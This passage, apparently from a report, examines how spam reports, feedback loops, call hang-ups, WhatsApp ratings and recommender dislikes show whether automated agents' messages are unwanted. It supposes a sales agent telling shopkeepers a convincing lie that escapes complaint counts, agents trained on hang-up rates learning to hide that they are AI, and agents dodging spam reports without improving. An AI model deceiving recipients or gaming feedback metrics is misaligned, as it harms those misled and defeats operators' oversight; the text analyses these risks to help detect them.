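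If an agent's complaint rate falls from 0.4% to 0.2% after its operator changes its instructions, the change may have worked, or Gmail may have started keeping the emails out of the inboxes of the people who minded them most. To tell which, the operator needs to know how much of the mail still reaches inboxes.

### What providers tell the sender

An operator can't tell from a spam rate which message someone objected to. Mailbox providers can supply this information through a feedback loop, in which they notify a sender when recipients mark its mail as spam. Three documents in the RFC series, where internet engineers publish technical standards and advice, describe how these loops work. RFC 5965 (2010) defines the format of a report, which is an email containing a short explanation for people, a block of fields for software, and a copy of the reported message or its headers. One field gives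 the type of complaint, and the article on feedback loops at doc.surf lists its values as abuse, fraud, virus and other. RFC 6449 (2011) covers how providers should check who is requesting reports and how senders should handle them. RFC 9477 (2023), which is experimental, lets a sender include an address for complaints in the header of each message, so that it doesn't have to register separately with every provider.

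The copy of the message is the most useful part for an agent's operator, because it shows which log to check. Whether the operator gets a copy depends on the recipient's email provider. Yahoo and Outlook report individual complaints, but Gmail and Apple do not, according to the documentation of OneSignal, a company that sends messages for other businesses. Twilio SendGrid's *Google Feedback Loop (Spam Complaints)* gives privacy as Gmail's reason.

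Twilio SendGrid, which also sends mail for other companies, automatically suppresses every address that arrives in an individual report, in effect putting it on a suppression list of people the sender must not contact again. This respects the wishes of the person who complained. An operator who only suppresses these addresses is listwashing, and will see complaints fall while everyone else is treated as before.

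Gmail instead reports complaints by category. Under the scheme in Google's *Feedback Loop*, a sender adds a header with its own identifier and up to three labels of its choice, such as the campaign, the customer and the type of message. Gmail then reports a label's spam percentage if it is unusually high, enough messages carry the label, and enough different people have complained.

The choice of labels determines what an operator can learn about its agents. In the earlier example, 700 agents each email ten people a week. A separate label for each agent would probably never produce a report, because ten messages are too few. A label for the version of the instructions that all 700 agents share would cover 7,000 messages a week. The operator could then see whether complaints rose after it changed the instructions, but not which agent caused them.

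Gmail's figures also arrive late. OneSignal puts the usual delay at one to two days, and Google says a correction can take up to seven days to appear in its compliance dashboard. Taylor and colleagues describe reputations that change "very quickly in some circumstances", so Gmail's filter can start protecting recipients before the operator has any figures to act on.

### Unsubscribing and complaining

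Recipients can also unsubscribe, and RFC 8058 (2017) describes how to make this work with one click. The sender puts two headers in each message, one with a web address for unsubscribing and one stating that the address accepts one-click requests. When the recipient clicks the mailbox provider's "Unsubscribe" button, the provider sends a request to that address, and the sender removes the recipient without showing a web page or asking for a login. The request has to be a POST, the kind a web form submits, because security software often opens the links in an email to inspect them. If opening the address were enough to unsubscribe, that software would remove people who hadn't clicked anything.

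Google requires one-click unsubscribe for marketing messages from bulk senders, and expects senders to act on each request within 48 hours. Transactional messages, such as receipts and password resets, are exempt. The click only has to remove the person from the mailing list that the message belongs to, so a firm can keep emailing them through its other lists.

An unsubscribe affects only the mail to the person who clicks, while the provider counts a spam report against the sender's mail to everyone else. Many people seem to use the spam button to unsubscribe as well as to report mail they think is illegitimate, so a spam report doesn't necessarily mean that the person objects to the mail as illegitimate. The email company Ongage tells senders in *The Google Postmaster ultimate guide* that customers tend to hit the spam button when they no longer want to hear from them, and recommends making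 it easy to unsubscribe. Google similarly warns in its FAQ that unwanted messages without one-click unsubscribe are more likely to be reported as spam. Google's *Method: domains.getComplianceStatus*, the reference page for software that reads Postmaster Tools data, includes a verdict for senders whose spam-reported messages mostly lack the one-click option.

This evidence is indirect. It comes from companies that handle a lot of email, and it suggests that some spam reports are really requests to unsubscribe, but it doesn't show what share of reports come from people who once signed up.

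A missing unsubscribe button could raise an agent's complaint rate substantially. Suppose that 300 of 100,000 inbox recipients want an agent's emails to stop. If the emails have a visible unsubscribe button, 240 people might use it and 60 might report spam, a complaint rate of 0.06%. If the button is missing and 200 of the 300 report spam, the rate is 0.2%. The agent wrote the same emails to the same people in both cases, but only the second rate exceeds Google's 0.1% limit. So if complaints fall after a company adds an unsubscribe link, as iLands did, that isn't evidence that the emails themselves have improved. An operator comparing two agents, or the same agent before and after such a change, should look at complaints and unsubscribes together.

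### What a sender's reputation measures

Taylor and colleagues define spam as "anything unwanted by the user". A complaint rate measures this well when a sender has a lot of mail in the inbox. With 100,000 inbox messages and a true rate of 0.1%, Gmail should receive about 100 reports, and random variation will usually leave the number between 80 and 120. If the agent starts annoying twice as many people, about 200 reports will arrive, which is too many to attribute to chance. Most people who are annoyed by a message never report it, but the change in reports is still informative as long as the share who do stays about the same. That share is more likely to be stable for one sender from week to week than to match between two senders with different audiences.

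The definition leaves out how badly a message hurts someone. A plain count of complaints treats an unsolicited advert the same as a phishing message, which tricks people into handing over passwords or money. Taylor and colleagues call unsolicited adverts merely annoying but say the consequences of falling for phishing can be severe, and they suggest giving more weight to errors on phishing.

Suppose a firm has two agents that each put 100,000 messages in inboxes. One sends a dull but accurate newsletter, and 200 people report it, a spam rate of 0.2%. The other sends shopkeepers the lie about the rival's card terminal, worded so convincingly that only 20 people report it, a rate of 0.02%. On complaints alone, Gmail would warn the firm about the newsletter but not about the lie. A deceived shopkeeper who is worried about security might well save the sender's address, which could help the lie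 spread, since Google notes that mail from an address in the recipient's contacts is less likely to go to spam.

Mailbox providers use signals besides complaints to stop dangerous mail. Kumaran's list includes characteristics of the IP address, the domain and the sender's authentication. Kumaran also reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure describes the whole system, so it can't show how much complaints contribute. These defences are built for recognisable threats such as malware and stolen identities, but the false claim about the terminal comes in an ordinary sales email that a real firm sends from its own authenticated domain.

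### An agent that sends a few tailored emails

Much of this system does not apply to small senders. Postmaster Tools may leave out data on days when a domain sends little mail, to protect recipients' privacy, and Google's *Top 10 Gmail sender issues* adds that a sender may need more volume before Google can analyse a request for help. The verdict on such a domain is "Not enough outgoing email". Iverson tells senders not to panic about this verdict, since it means only that Google lacks the data to judge. For the same reason, an operator should not treat it as a clean record.

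Suppose an agent researches its targets and sends 50 tailored emails a week. A single complaint makes its complaint rate for the week 2%, twenty times Google's recommended limit, so one bad-tempered recipient can make a good agent look bad. A week without complaints is also weak evidence that an agent is good. If each recipient has a 2% chance of complaining, the agent still has a 36% chance of receiving no complaints that week, compared with 95% if each recipient's chance is 0.1%.

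Google's sender requirements also leave out much business email, because they cover personal Gmail accounts but not Google Workspace, the version that companies and other organisations use for their own domains. GMass, which sells software for cold email (unsolicited sales messages to people the sender has never dealt with), concludes that the rules for bulk senders hardly affect its customers, because they write mostly to businesses and rarely email as many as 5,000 personal Gmail accounts a day. GMass has an interest in reassuring its customers, but Google's FAQ supports the point about Workspace. A sales or research agent writes to the same kinds of people as those customers do.

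Some senders deliberately keep their volume low. *SPF/DKIM/DMARC et.al* (Levine, 2025) describes business spam sent from throwaway accounts at large mail providers, probably in batches of 1,000 or fewer because an account can't send more. This mail passes authentication and benefits from the provider's excellent domain reputation. Taylor and colleagues had described the same tactic years earlier. An agent with an ordinary webmail account also benefits from the provider's reputation, even if its operator never intended to hide.

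Pooling can restore some of the signal. Gmail adds up everything that a primary domain sends, including mail from its subdomains, so a platform whose 700 agents share one domain has a single reputation and a single spam rate. At ten emails per agent per week, the domain sends 1,000 messages a day. This is still below the bulk threshold, but it gives Gmail and the platform far more data than any one agent's record. If the agents instead use 700 separate domains, each domain sends only ten emails a week, and Postmaster Tools will probably show no spam rate for any of them. The drawback of pooling is that careful agents share the consequences of careless ones. Google also holds companies responsible for the mail they send for clients, and recommends that they publish an address for abuse reports and immediately remove any client who sends spam.

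## What do hang-ups, blocks and opt-outs reveal about automated calls and messages?

Phone companies and WhatsApp also judge senders by how people react to them. Unlike email, calls let people react by hanging up. Hang-ups are quick and very common, but they are harder to interpret than spam reports because even welcome calls end with someone hanging up.

### How a phone number gets a spam label

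Phone networks often leave call labelling to specialist companies such as Hiya, which labels calls for companies including AT&T, Samsung and Virgin Media O2. Its software checks each call against the number's history and live data, and the phone may then show a warning such as "Telemarketer" or block the call. Hiya's *Caller reputation and spam label help* explains the grades, from A to D, that a business can see for each of its numbers.

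| Grade | What it reflects | Why a low grade can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity | Whether the number has a calling history | The number may simply be new |
| Connection | Whether people answer | They may want the call but not recognise the number |
| Engagement | Whether people stay on the line | Some calls, such as appointment reminders, are short by design |
| Sentiment | Whether people block or report the number | They may object to a call at dinner time, whatever it was about |

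Hiya describes sentiment as one of the strongest indicators, because blocking a number goes further than ignoring it. Hiya also treats a missing history as a warning sign, whereas Gmail only tells a small sender that it lacks data. Hiya's reason is that callers sometimes switch numbers to escape a spam label. If an operator gives every new agent its own phone number, each agent therefore starts with a poor maturity grade, though even a handful of calls will improve it.

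A single report does not trigger a spam label. Hiya's *Spam labeling* (2023) describes a threshold that shifts with scammers' tactics, calling patterns and recipients' reactions, so an operator has no fixed target like Gmail's 0.1%.

A spam label can also perpetuate itself, because people are less likely to answer a labeled call and unanswered calls lower the number's connection grade. Other people don't answer because they can't tell who is calling. In October 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed requiring certain phone companies to pass on a verified caller name, according to Mintz's *FCC Proposes New Rules for Call Branding and Caller ID Verification* (2025). If people could see who was calling, an unanswered call would be better evidence that they did not want the call.

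Call length can mislead in a similar way. In its advice to businesses, Hiya treats calls under about 15 seconds as quick hang-ups, and so as a sign that the call was unwanted. But a fraud alert can deliver its whole message in that time. Commsrisk, a telecoms news site, reports a complaint from NAFCU, a trade body for US credit unions. One credit union calculated that two phone companies had blocked more than 100,000 of its calls in three months of 2019. NAFCU said that many short calls from a toll-free number can trigger blocking, and that a credit union's fraud alerts can fit this pattern.

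ACA International, which represents debt collectors, cites a study of 220,000 calls from 561 numbers. Networks blocked more than 21% of the calls from lawful callers and labelled more than 25% of the rest. Debt collectors stand to benefit from such findings, and people may still want a warning about a lawful call. The study is therefore better evidence that labelling affects many legitimate businesses than that the labels are wrong.

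The FCC has chosen a single code, 603+, for notifying callers when analytics have blocked a call on an internet-based phone network, so that they can correct mistakes. An operator can count these codes as it would count email failure notices. Calls that go through with a spam warning are harder to spot, because the operator may see only that fewer people answer.

### Blocks and reports on WhatsApp

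To message someone on WhatsApp who has not recently written to it, a business must use a template, a message with wording approved by WhatsApp's owner, Meta. In Meta's *Template quality rating*, green means little or no negative feedback, while yellow and red mean that several people have responded badly or that few are reading the message. Meta automatically stops a template that reaches the lowest rating. According to Meta's *Template pausing*, the first pause lasts three hours and the second six, and the third time Meta disables the template.

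A template rating applies to one piece of text, so the operator can see which message people disliked. Gmail's spam rate covers a whole domain and can't show that. But an agent that writes a new reply to each person in an open conversation doesn't use templates, so the operator has no template rating to show which replies caused offence.

Meta also rates the phone number. AWS's *Understanding phone number quality rating in WhatsApp* explains that this rating covers the past seven days, gives more weight to recent messages, and uses blocks, reports and the reasons people give for blocking. Those reasons include "No longer needed", "Didn't sign up", "Spam" and "Offensive messages", according to GoHighLevel Assist's *About your WhatsApp Business phone number's quality rating*. They can distinguish a customer who blocks the number because their parcel has arrived from a stranger who blocks it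 because they never asked for the messages.

WhatsApp limits how many different people a business can message in 24 hours if they haven't written to it first. Until October 2025, a phone number that stayed flagged for a poor rating for seven days dropped to the next lower limit. Meta has ended this penalty, according to its *Upcoming changes to messaging limits*, and quality now matters mainly when a business wants to expand. Meta's *Messaging Limits* says a new business starts at 250 people and can move up to 2,000, 10,000, 100,000 and finally no limit. Each step above 2,000 requires high-quality messages and use of at least half the current limit in the past week. All of a business's numbers share one limit, so an operator can't extend an agent's reach by registering more of them.

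The system is therefore better at restraining a new agent that people dislike than an established one that gets worse. If an agent reaches 100,000 people a day with harmless delivery updates and then starts sending misleading offers, blocks will no longer lower its limit. Meta can still pause the templates, and it warns that repeated low ratings may eventually affect the phone number.

### Opting out of texts

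People can usually stop a company's texts by replying STOP. A US rule adopted in 2024 also lets them withdraw consent to calls and texts by "any reasonable method" that makes the wish clear, as Kelley Drye's *Important Robocall Regulatory Updates* (2026) explains. An agent that recognises only STOP would keep texting someone who had written "please leave me alone", and its operator would undercount opt-outs.

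A disputed part of the rule, known as "revoke all", would apply one opt-out request to both marketing and informational messages that need consent. In January 2026 the FCC extended a waiver of this requirement. The scope of an opt-out affects what the opt-out rate means. If replying STOP to a clinic's advert also ended its appointment reminders, some annoyed patients would put up with the adverts to keep the reminders, and the opt-out rate would fall even though the adverts were no more welcome.

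### Why people hang up

A person may hang up because the call is unwanted, the line is bad, the task is finished, or they dislike talking to a machine. Call length alone can't separate these causes, but transcripts can help.

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied job interviews at a recruitment company in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs between March and June 2025 and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to three groups. An AI voice agent was to interview 40,103 applicants, human recruiters were to interview 13,557, and the other 13,396 could choose between the two. The agent said at the start of each call that it was an AI, and explained that a human would make the hiring decision. Jabarian and Henkel then used a language model to sort the available transcripts, which covered about half of the applications, by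 how the interview went.

| What happened in the interview | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| It covered most of the planned topics and closed naturally | 39% | 42% |
| The interviewer screened the applicant out | 25% | 7% |
| The applicant was unavailable | 9% | 14% |
| The applicant was unresponsive or distracted | 7% | 12% |
| The phone connection failed | 10% | 11% |
| The AI system failed | 0% | 7% |
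| The applicant refused to continue with an AI | 0% | 5% |
| Other | 11% | 1% |

More than half of the AI interviews fell short of a full conversation, but only 5% did so because the applicant openly refused to talk to an AI. Technical faults accounted for 18%. An operator who counted every incomplete call as an objection to the AI would usually have been wrong.

The 5% may still be too low, because it includes only people who gave the AI as their reason. Applicants were also more likely to be unavailable or unresponsive when the AI called, by five percentage points in each case. Some of them may have made an excuse or stopped responding because they disliked the AI. If that explained all of both differences, the total would be 15%. It probably explains only part of them, because human recruiters screened out many more applicants and so ended some conversations before the applicant could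 lose interest.

Most applicants did not seem to mind the AI. Of those who could choose, 78% chose it, and applicants' average willingness to recommend the company was 8.97 out of 10 after AI interviews and 8.84 after human ones, a difference that could easily be chance. But only 14% of those invited to the survey completed it, and people who had refused to talk to an AI may have been less likely to complete it. In the July 2026 version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel also report that the workers hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

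These people had applied for a job, so they had a good reason to stay on the line. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, cautions that results from one company, labour market and type of job may not apply to others.

### Debtors who didn't hang up any sooner

Debtors have more reason to end a call. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese consumer lender that uses AI and human callers to chase late payments. For the main experiment, the lender randomly selected a tenth of the larger debts owed by borrowers who had fallen behind for a second time. Human callers handled half of these debts throughout. AI callers handled the other half from the second to the fifth day after the payment was due, and humans took over on the sixth.

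When Choi and colleagues compared the first calls that borrowers answered, AI calls were about as likely as human calls to end within ten seconds, even though the AI's voice was easy to recognise as synthetic. But AI calls were 31 seconds shorter on average, after adjusting for the time of day. The share of borrowers who promised to pay was also 21 percentage points lower with AI calls, and the share who paid that day was 18 points lower.

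By the fifth day, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount, counting later payments at a slight discount. Human callers closed most of this gap within days, but 0.7 points remained a year later, or 7 yuan for a borrower who was 1,000 yuan behind. Borrowers who had first heard from the AI were also 2.3 points more likely to miss their next monthly payment and 1.3 points more likely to miss the twelfth. Missed payments also harm borrowers, through late fees and, eventually, damaged credit records. An operator who tracked only quick hang-ups would have had no warning of these effects.

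The lasting damage may not have come from talking to a machine. Borrowers whose first call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced human also paid less at first, but mostly caught up. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that AI contact has an unusual effect. But they acknowledge that even those human callers were much more effective than the AI, so an equally ineffective human might have done the same damage.

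A simpler explanation for the shorter calls is that the AI ended a call when it could not classify the borrower's answer. It matched each answer against seven categories, such as agreeing to pay or asking for more time. Shouting or complaining about the annoying calls fitted none of them, so the AI politely said goodbye. A count of borrowers who hung up would therefore miss some of the clearest objections. The debts in the study date from 2021 and 2022, and current voice agents can handle a much wider range of answers, but their operators still have to decide to record objections.

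### How disclosure affects the hang-up rate

An earlier experiment by Luo and colleagues (2019), summarised by Choi and colleagues, tested disclosure directly. AI callers offering borrowers an attractive loan renewal did as well as proficient human salespeople when they did not say they were AI. When they said so at the start, their success rate fell by 80%, and customers rated them as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Because a customer can listen to the end and still say no, the fall in sales doesn't show how many more customers hung up.

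It is therefore unclear how many people hang up because of disclosure. The debt study found hardly any difference in early hang-ups, although borrowers could hear that the caller was a machine. In the interview study, 5% openly refused to continue, but every AI interview began with disclosure, so there is no undisclosed group for comparison. The effect probably depends on how much people want something from the call.

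Even a small increase in hang-ups caused by disclosing that a caller is an AI can mislead an operator. Suppose two versions of a sales agent each reach 1,000 shopkeepers and annoy 100 of them into hanging up early. One version also discloses that it is an AI, which leads another 50 to hang up. Its early hang-up rate is 15%, compared with 10% for the version that passes as human. An operator who picks the version with the lower rate will pick the one that hides what it is, and 50 of the shopkeepers who stay on the line would have hung up if they had known. Training an agent to avoid hang-ups could teach it to hide that it is an AI, even if nobody intended that.

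To avoid rewarding agents that hide that they are automated, an operator can first check the recordings for disclosure, then compare hang-up rates only between agents that disclose in the same way and at the same point in the call.

The law already requires disclosure in some places. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide AI systems for interacting with people to design them so that people learn, by the time the interaction begins, that they are dealing with an AI. The Act set this duty to start on 2 August 2026. The duty does not apply where the use of AI is already obvious, so it matters most for convincing voices, whose users have the most to gain from concealing that they are AI.

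In February 2024, the US FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Companies generally need a person's consent before calling with such a voice, and the message must identify who is responsible for the call. It can do so without revealing that the voice is an AI, and the ruling did not itself require that disclosure.

### What makes a hang-up more informative

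The timing of a hang-up can rule out some causes. If someone leaves before the agent has spoken, they can't be objecting to anything it said. Hiya warns that people are quick to hang up when they say "hello" and hear silence. Voice agents are prone to such pauses because they have to turn speech into text, compose an answer and turn it back into speech. An operator that logs the length of each pause can check whether people are leaving because the agent is slow. A hang-up just after the agent discloses that it is an AI suggests a different problem from one just after it states the price. A hang-up after it confirms a booking probably means the task is finished.

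The words just before a hang-up are often better evidence than its timing, because one person may say "Thanks, bye" and another "I told you people to stop calling" at the same point in a call. To use those words, the operator needs a transcript and a system that marks objections separately from answers it failed to understand.

Checking whether people later block the number also helps. Suppose people answer 1,000 calls, 100 of them unwanted. Sixty of the unwanted calls end within 15 seconds, but so do 90 of the others, because the line drops or the message is short. Only 40% of the short calls are therefore unwanted. If 20 of the 60 people with unwanted short calls block the number, and only one of the 90 others does, then 20 of the 21 short calls followed by a block are unwanted, about 95%. But this stricter signal covers only 20 of the 100 unwanted calls, while short calls alone cover 60.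 An operator could use blocks to choose which recordings to review first, and short calls to track changes in the overall rate of unwanted calls.

Having people call a random part of the same list is the best way to find out whether the agent itself is the problem. If 12% of people hang up early on human callers and 17% on the agent, the extra five points come from something about the agent, such as its voice, its pauses or its disclosure. The other 12 points probably reflect the list, the offer or the time of day, and replacing the agent with a person would not prevent those hang-ups.

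This comparison can't detect a harm that both kinds of caller cause. If the human callers tell the same lie as the agent about the rival's card terminal, the two hang-up rates may be identical. Both may also be low, since fraud victims often stay on the line.

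## What have recommender systems learned from dislikes, surveys and unsubscribes?

Phone networks and WhatsApp judge a sender after people have reacted. Recommender systems, the software that picks posts and videos for each person on platforms such as X, YouTube and Facebook, also try to predict reactions. Before showing someone a post, they estimate how likely that person is to like, reply to, hide or report it. They can do this because the same people keep coming back and react to many items, so the platform has a history for each person.

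### Why clicks were not enough

People click on a video before they have seen it, so a click mostly measures the appeal of the title and thumbnail. A platform that ranks by clicks rewards titles that promise more than the video delivers. Watch time is a better measure, because people leave a video that disappoints them, but it can't distinguish an hour someone enjoyed from one they regret.

According to Search Engine Journal, YouTube's recommender takes account of viewers' satisfaction because the company wanted to know how they feel as well as what they do. YouTube measures satisfaction through surveys and other feedback. For example, Social Media Today reports that someone who has watched a clip for 20 minutes may be asked whether they enjoyed it and how many stars they would give it. YouTube also treats a dislike as a sign that the person probably didn't enjoy the video.

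### How X combines likes and reports in one score

X, formerly Twitter, ranks the posts it could show a person with a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability), over all the actions the person might take

Each probability is an estimate for one reader and one post. X chooses the weights, which are positive for actions such as liking and replying, and negative for muting, blocking, reporting and clicking "Not interested".

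Twitter first published its formula for scoring posts in 2023. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists a weight of −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report. In a worked example in *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a 2% chance of negative feedback took 1.48 off a post's score, while a 20% chance of a like added 0.1 and a 5% chance of a reply added 0.675. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the high negative weight because it let people improve their feeds by marking what they didn't want. Outsiders could check little else. The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* pointed out that the code lacked key parameters and the data.

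X published much more on 13 August 2026, including its working weights and the code that filters posts, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. It has changed the weights several times since. The weights in the table date from late November or soon after and come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, a user who reads every release with the help of an AI model. The probabilities are invented and describe two posts by someone who follows the reader and whom the reader follows. One post has holiday photos, and the other taunts people who vote the way the reader does.

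| Action | Weight | Photos: probability | Photos: points | Taunt: probability | Taunt: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.708 | 10% | 0.071 | 5% | 0.035 |
| Reply | 20 | 2% | 0.400 | 6% | 1.200 |
| Click | 0.274 | 10% | 0.027 | 10% | 0.027 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 | 0.4% | −0.223 | 0.8% | −0.446 |
| Mute | −58.8 | 0.05% | −0.029 | 0.1% | −0.059 |
| Block | −31.2 | 0.02% | −0.006 | 0.04% | −0.012 |
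| Report | −234 | 0.02% | −0.047 | 0.04% | −0.094 |
| Score | | | 0.19 | | 0.65 |

The reader is half as likely to like the taunt and twice as likely to hide, mute, block or report it. It still scores more than three times as high, because the reader is also three times as likely to argue with it, and the formula counts angry and friendly replies the same. The real formula includes about sixty actions, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, rather than the seven used here, but the same thing can happen.

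As a remedy, X has been building software that labels posts that seem to push people into replying. X says a labelled post gets no points for predicted replies. Without those points, the taunt would score −0.55. Mick could not confirm that X has switched this remedy on, because one setting is missing from the public code. A taunt that doesn't openly ask for replies might also escape the label.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, so rare actions need large weights to have any effect. One report therefore doesn't cancel hundreds of likes, even though its weight is 330 times that of a like. In the table, the risk of a report lowers the photos' score by less than the chance of a like raises it. Larger weights also don't always go with stronger reactions. A mute has almost twice the weight of a block, although Hiya treats blocking as one of the clearest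 signs that someone objects to a caller.

The weight on "Not interested" has grown from −43.2 in August to −55.72, but the weight on likes has grown too. If a like was worth 0.5 in August, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports, the weight on "Not interested" has gone from about 86 times that of a like to about 79 times. A larger penalty therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a platform is taking objections more seriously, and anyone tracking how a company treats complaints also has to look at what it rewards.

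### Asking a few people and predicting the rest

Few people press a button to say what they don't want. Meta (2022) reported that the "Show more" and "Show less" buttons on Facebook get a small number of presses compared with the billions of examples it gets from likes and other interactions. Survey answers are rarer still, so platforms ask a small sample of users and train a model to predict what everyone else would have answered.

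Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes using surveys to help rank short videos. Each day Meta asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video they just watched matches their interests. It reduces each of the thousands of daily answers to a yes or a no and trains a small model to predict them. The model's inputs include the main ranking system's existing predictions, such as how likely the person is to like or share the video, so it in effect learns which kinds of behaviour go with a yes. It can then estimate the chance of a yes for people who have never seen the survey. Meta adds this estimate to the ranking formula as another term, which modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one.

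Not everyone who sees the question answers it, and Meta weights the answers to correct for this. Suppose it asks 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users. Of the heavy users, 200 answer and 140 of those (70%) say yes. Of the light users, 50 answer and 20 of those (40%) say yes. The raw share of yes answers is 160 out of 250, or 64%. Weighting the two groups equally, since Meta asked the same number of each, gives 55%. The correction works only if the light users who answered resemble the light users who didn't.

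Meta compared the new model with the rules of thumb it had been using to guess people's interests from their behaviour.

| Measure | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all verdicts that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Meta does not say what share of the videos in the test matched the person's interests, but either column of figures implies that it was about 39%. A rule that always answered "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. Meta had learned surprisingly little from behaviour about what people thought of the videos. The survey model is a real improvement but still makes many mistakes. Out of 1,000 videos, about 393 would match. The model would pick out 411 as matches, of which 260 would be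 right, and it would miss the other 133.

In a test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The ratings were likely to improve because Meta trained the model to predict them. The rise in engagement matters more to whether companies adopt the method, because it means Meta could please people without losing engagement.

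Violations of Meta's content rules, the measure closest to harm, fell by only 0.34%, less than the other measures changed. The survey asks whether a video matches someone's interests, and a video selling a fake cure can match a sick person's interests very well. Approval ratings for chatbots have the same problem, since people may well approve of an answer that harms them.

### Training on dislikes

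A recommender can use dislikes as information about the person, or it can learn directly from them which items to stop recommending. Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, tested both approaches on a Google platform for short-form content with billions of users.

They worked on the first stage of the system, called retrieval, which picks a few hundred candidates from a huge collection before a second stage ranks them. The retrieval model gives each item a probability p of being the right thing to recommend next. For an item that the person liked, training reduces the loss −log(p), which pushes p towards 1. Wang and colleagues added a second loss for items that the person disliked or skipped:

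loss for an unwanted item = −log(1 − p)

This loss is zero when p is zero and grows as p rises, so training pushes p down. Its slope is 1/(1 − p), which is about 1 at p = 0.001. Reversing the sign of the first loss gives log(p), which would also push p down, but its slope is 1/p, which is 1,000 at p = 0.001 and grows without limit as p shrinks. Training would therefore push hardest on items that the model has already nearly excluded.

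On the platform's homepage, training on dislikes lowered the dislike rate by 2.44% and made people 9.60% less likely to dislike the same creator's work again. Using the same dislikes only as input information about the person lowered the dislike rate by 0.34%, which could be chance. In the platform's full-screen feed, training on skips raised Google's measure of overall enjoyment by 0.40%, although skips, which are far more common than dislikes, are weaker evidence about any one item.

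Fewer dislikes could mean only that people had stopped pressing the button. Wang and colleagues had a check on this in dismissals, which the model had not been trained on. The number of people who dismissed a recommendation fell by 2.05%, while the number of viewers fell by only 0.14%. An agent's operator can run a similar check by acting on one reaction, such as spam reports, and only monitoring another, such as blocks. If reports fall and blocks don't, the agent may have found a way to avoid reports without treating people any better.

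A fall of 2.44% is small, but a simulation by the same team shows that the model does respond to dislikes. The team simulated 2,000 users viewing 50 items each, in two versions that differed only in whether the user disliked the last item. After the dislike, the retrieval model recommended about 61% fewer items on the same subject and 64% fewer from the same creator. However, the simulation measures only what is recommended after a dislike. Most dislikes on a real platform probably concern items unlike anything the person has disliked before, and learning from feedback does little to prevent those. The platform's later stages also handled dislikes already, which left less for the change to fix.

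### Two audits of YouTube's buttons

*Meager and inadequate* describes a 2022 experiment in which Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested whether YouTube's feedback buttons do what people expect. Volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on every video and randomly assigned each person to one of five groups. In four groups, the button secretly pressed a different YouTube control: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". In the fifth, it did nothing. Research assistants then reviewed about 40,000 pairs of videos, judging whether a video YouTube recommended was too similar to one the volunteer had rejected earlier.

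Even the best user control prevented fewer than half of the unwanted recommendations. "Don't recommend channel" and "Remove from watch history" worked better than the other two, which had very little effect.

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) found a much larger effect for "Not interested", one of the buttons that Mozilla had found weakest. Their automated accounts each watched 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics, then tried 40 times to get rid of the topic. Clicking "Not interested" removed 88% of the topic's videos from the homepage on average, while "Don't recommend channel" removed 49%. Accounts that only refreshed the page saw 32% more of the topic's videos.

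| | Mozilla | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who pressed the button | Volunteers, on anything they disliked | Automated accounts, on one topic |
| How often | As often as each volunteer chose | Up to 40 times in a row |
| What happened in between | Volunteers went on watching as usual | The accounts watched nothing on the topic |
| Where and when the test looked | Homepage and sidebar, over weeks | Top ten recommendations, straight afterwards |

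The two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues point out that Mozilla's volunteers might have kept watching videos like those they had rejected, giving YouTube the opposite signal from the button. Repetition probably matters as well, since a single click on "Not interested" is more ambiguous than forty on the same topic. Repeated use of "Don't recommend channel" is less effective, because it removes one channel at a time and YouTube fills the gap with similar ones. In the automated accounts, nearly all the unwanted videos that remained after using that button came from channels the account had not yet rejected.

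The 88% is also less precise than it looks, because each combination of button and topic was tested on only five accounts with ten recommendations each. One of the four results behind the average, for example, is a fall from 21 videos to one. Mozilla's figure better reflects what an ordinary person gets from pressing a button, while the 88% reflects what a very persistent person could achieve.

Neither audit found that negative feedback had much effect on the recommendations shown beside a playing video. Mozilla found a weaker effect there than on the homepage, and Liu and colleagues found no significant change. The video someone is watching seems to influence these recommendations more than anything they have said they don't want.

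Many people never use YouTube's "Not interested" button. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, adjusted to match adult YouTube users in the US, 56% knew the button existed. Of those who knew of it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to get rid of them. Multiplying the two suggests that somewhat under half of the people with a reason to use the button had ever done so. Mozilla found that people gave more feedback when the button was easier to use. Volunteers who could reject a video with one click gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's own menus. A few very active volunteers made that difference inconclusive, but without them the rates were 50 and 23, a gap well beyond chance.

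Moving a complaint button, like adding an unsubscribe link, can therefore change an agent's complaint rate even if the agent behaves as before.

### What people respond to and what they say they want

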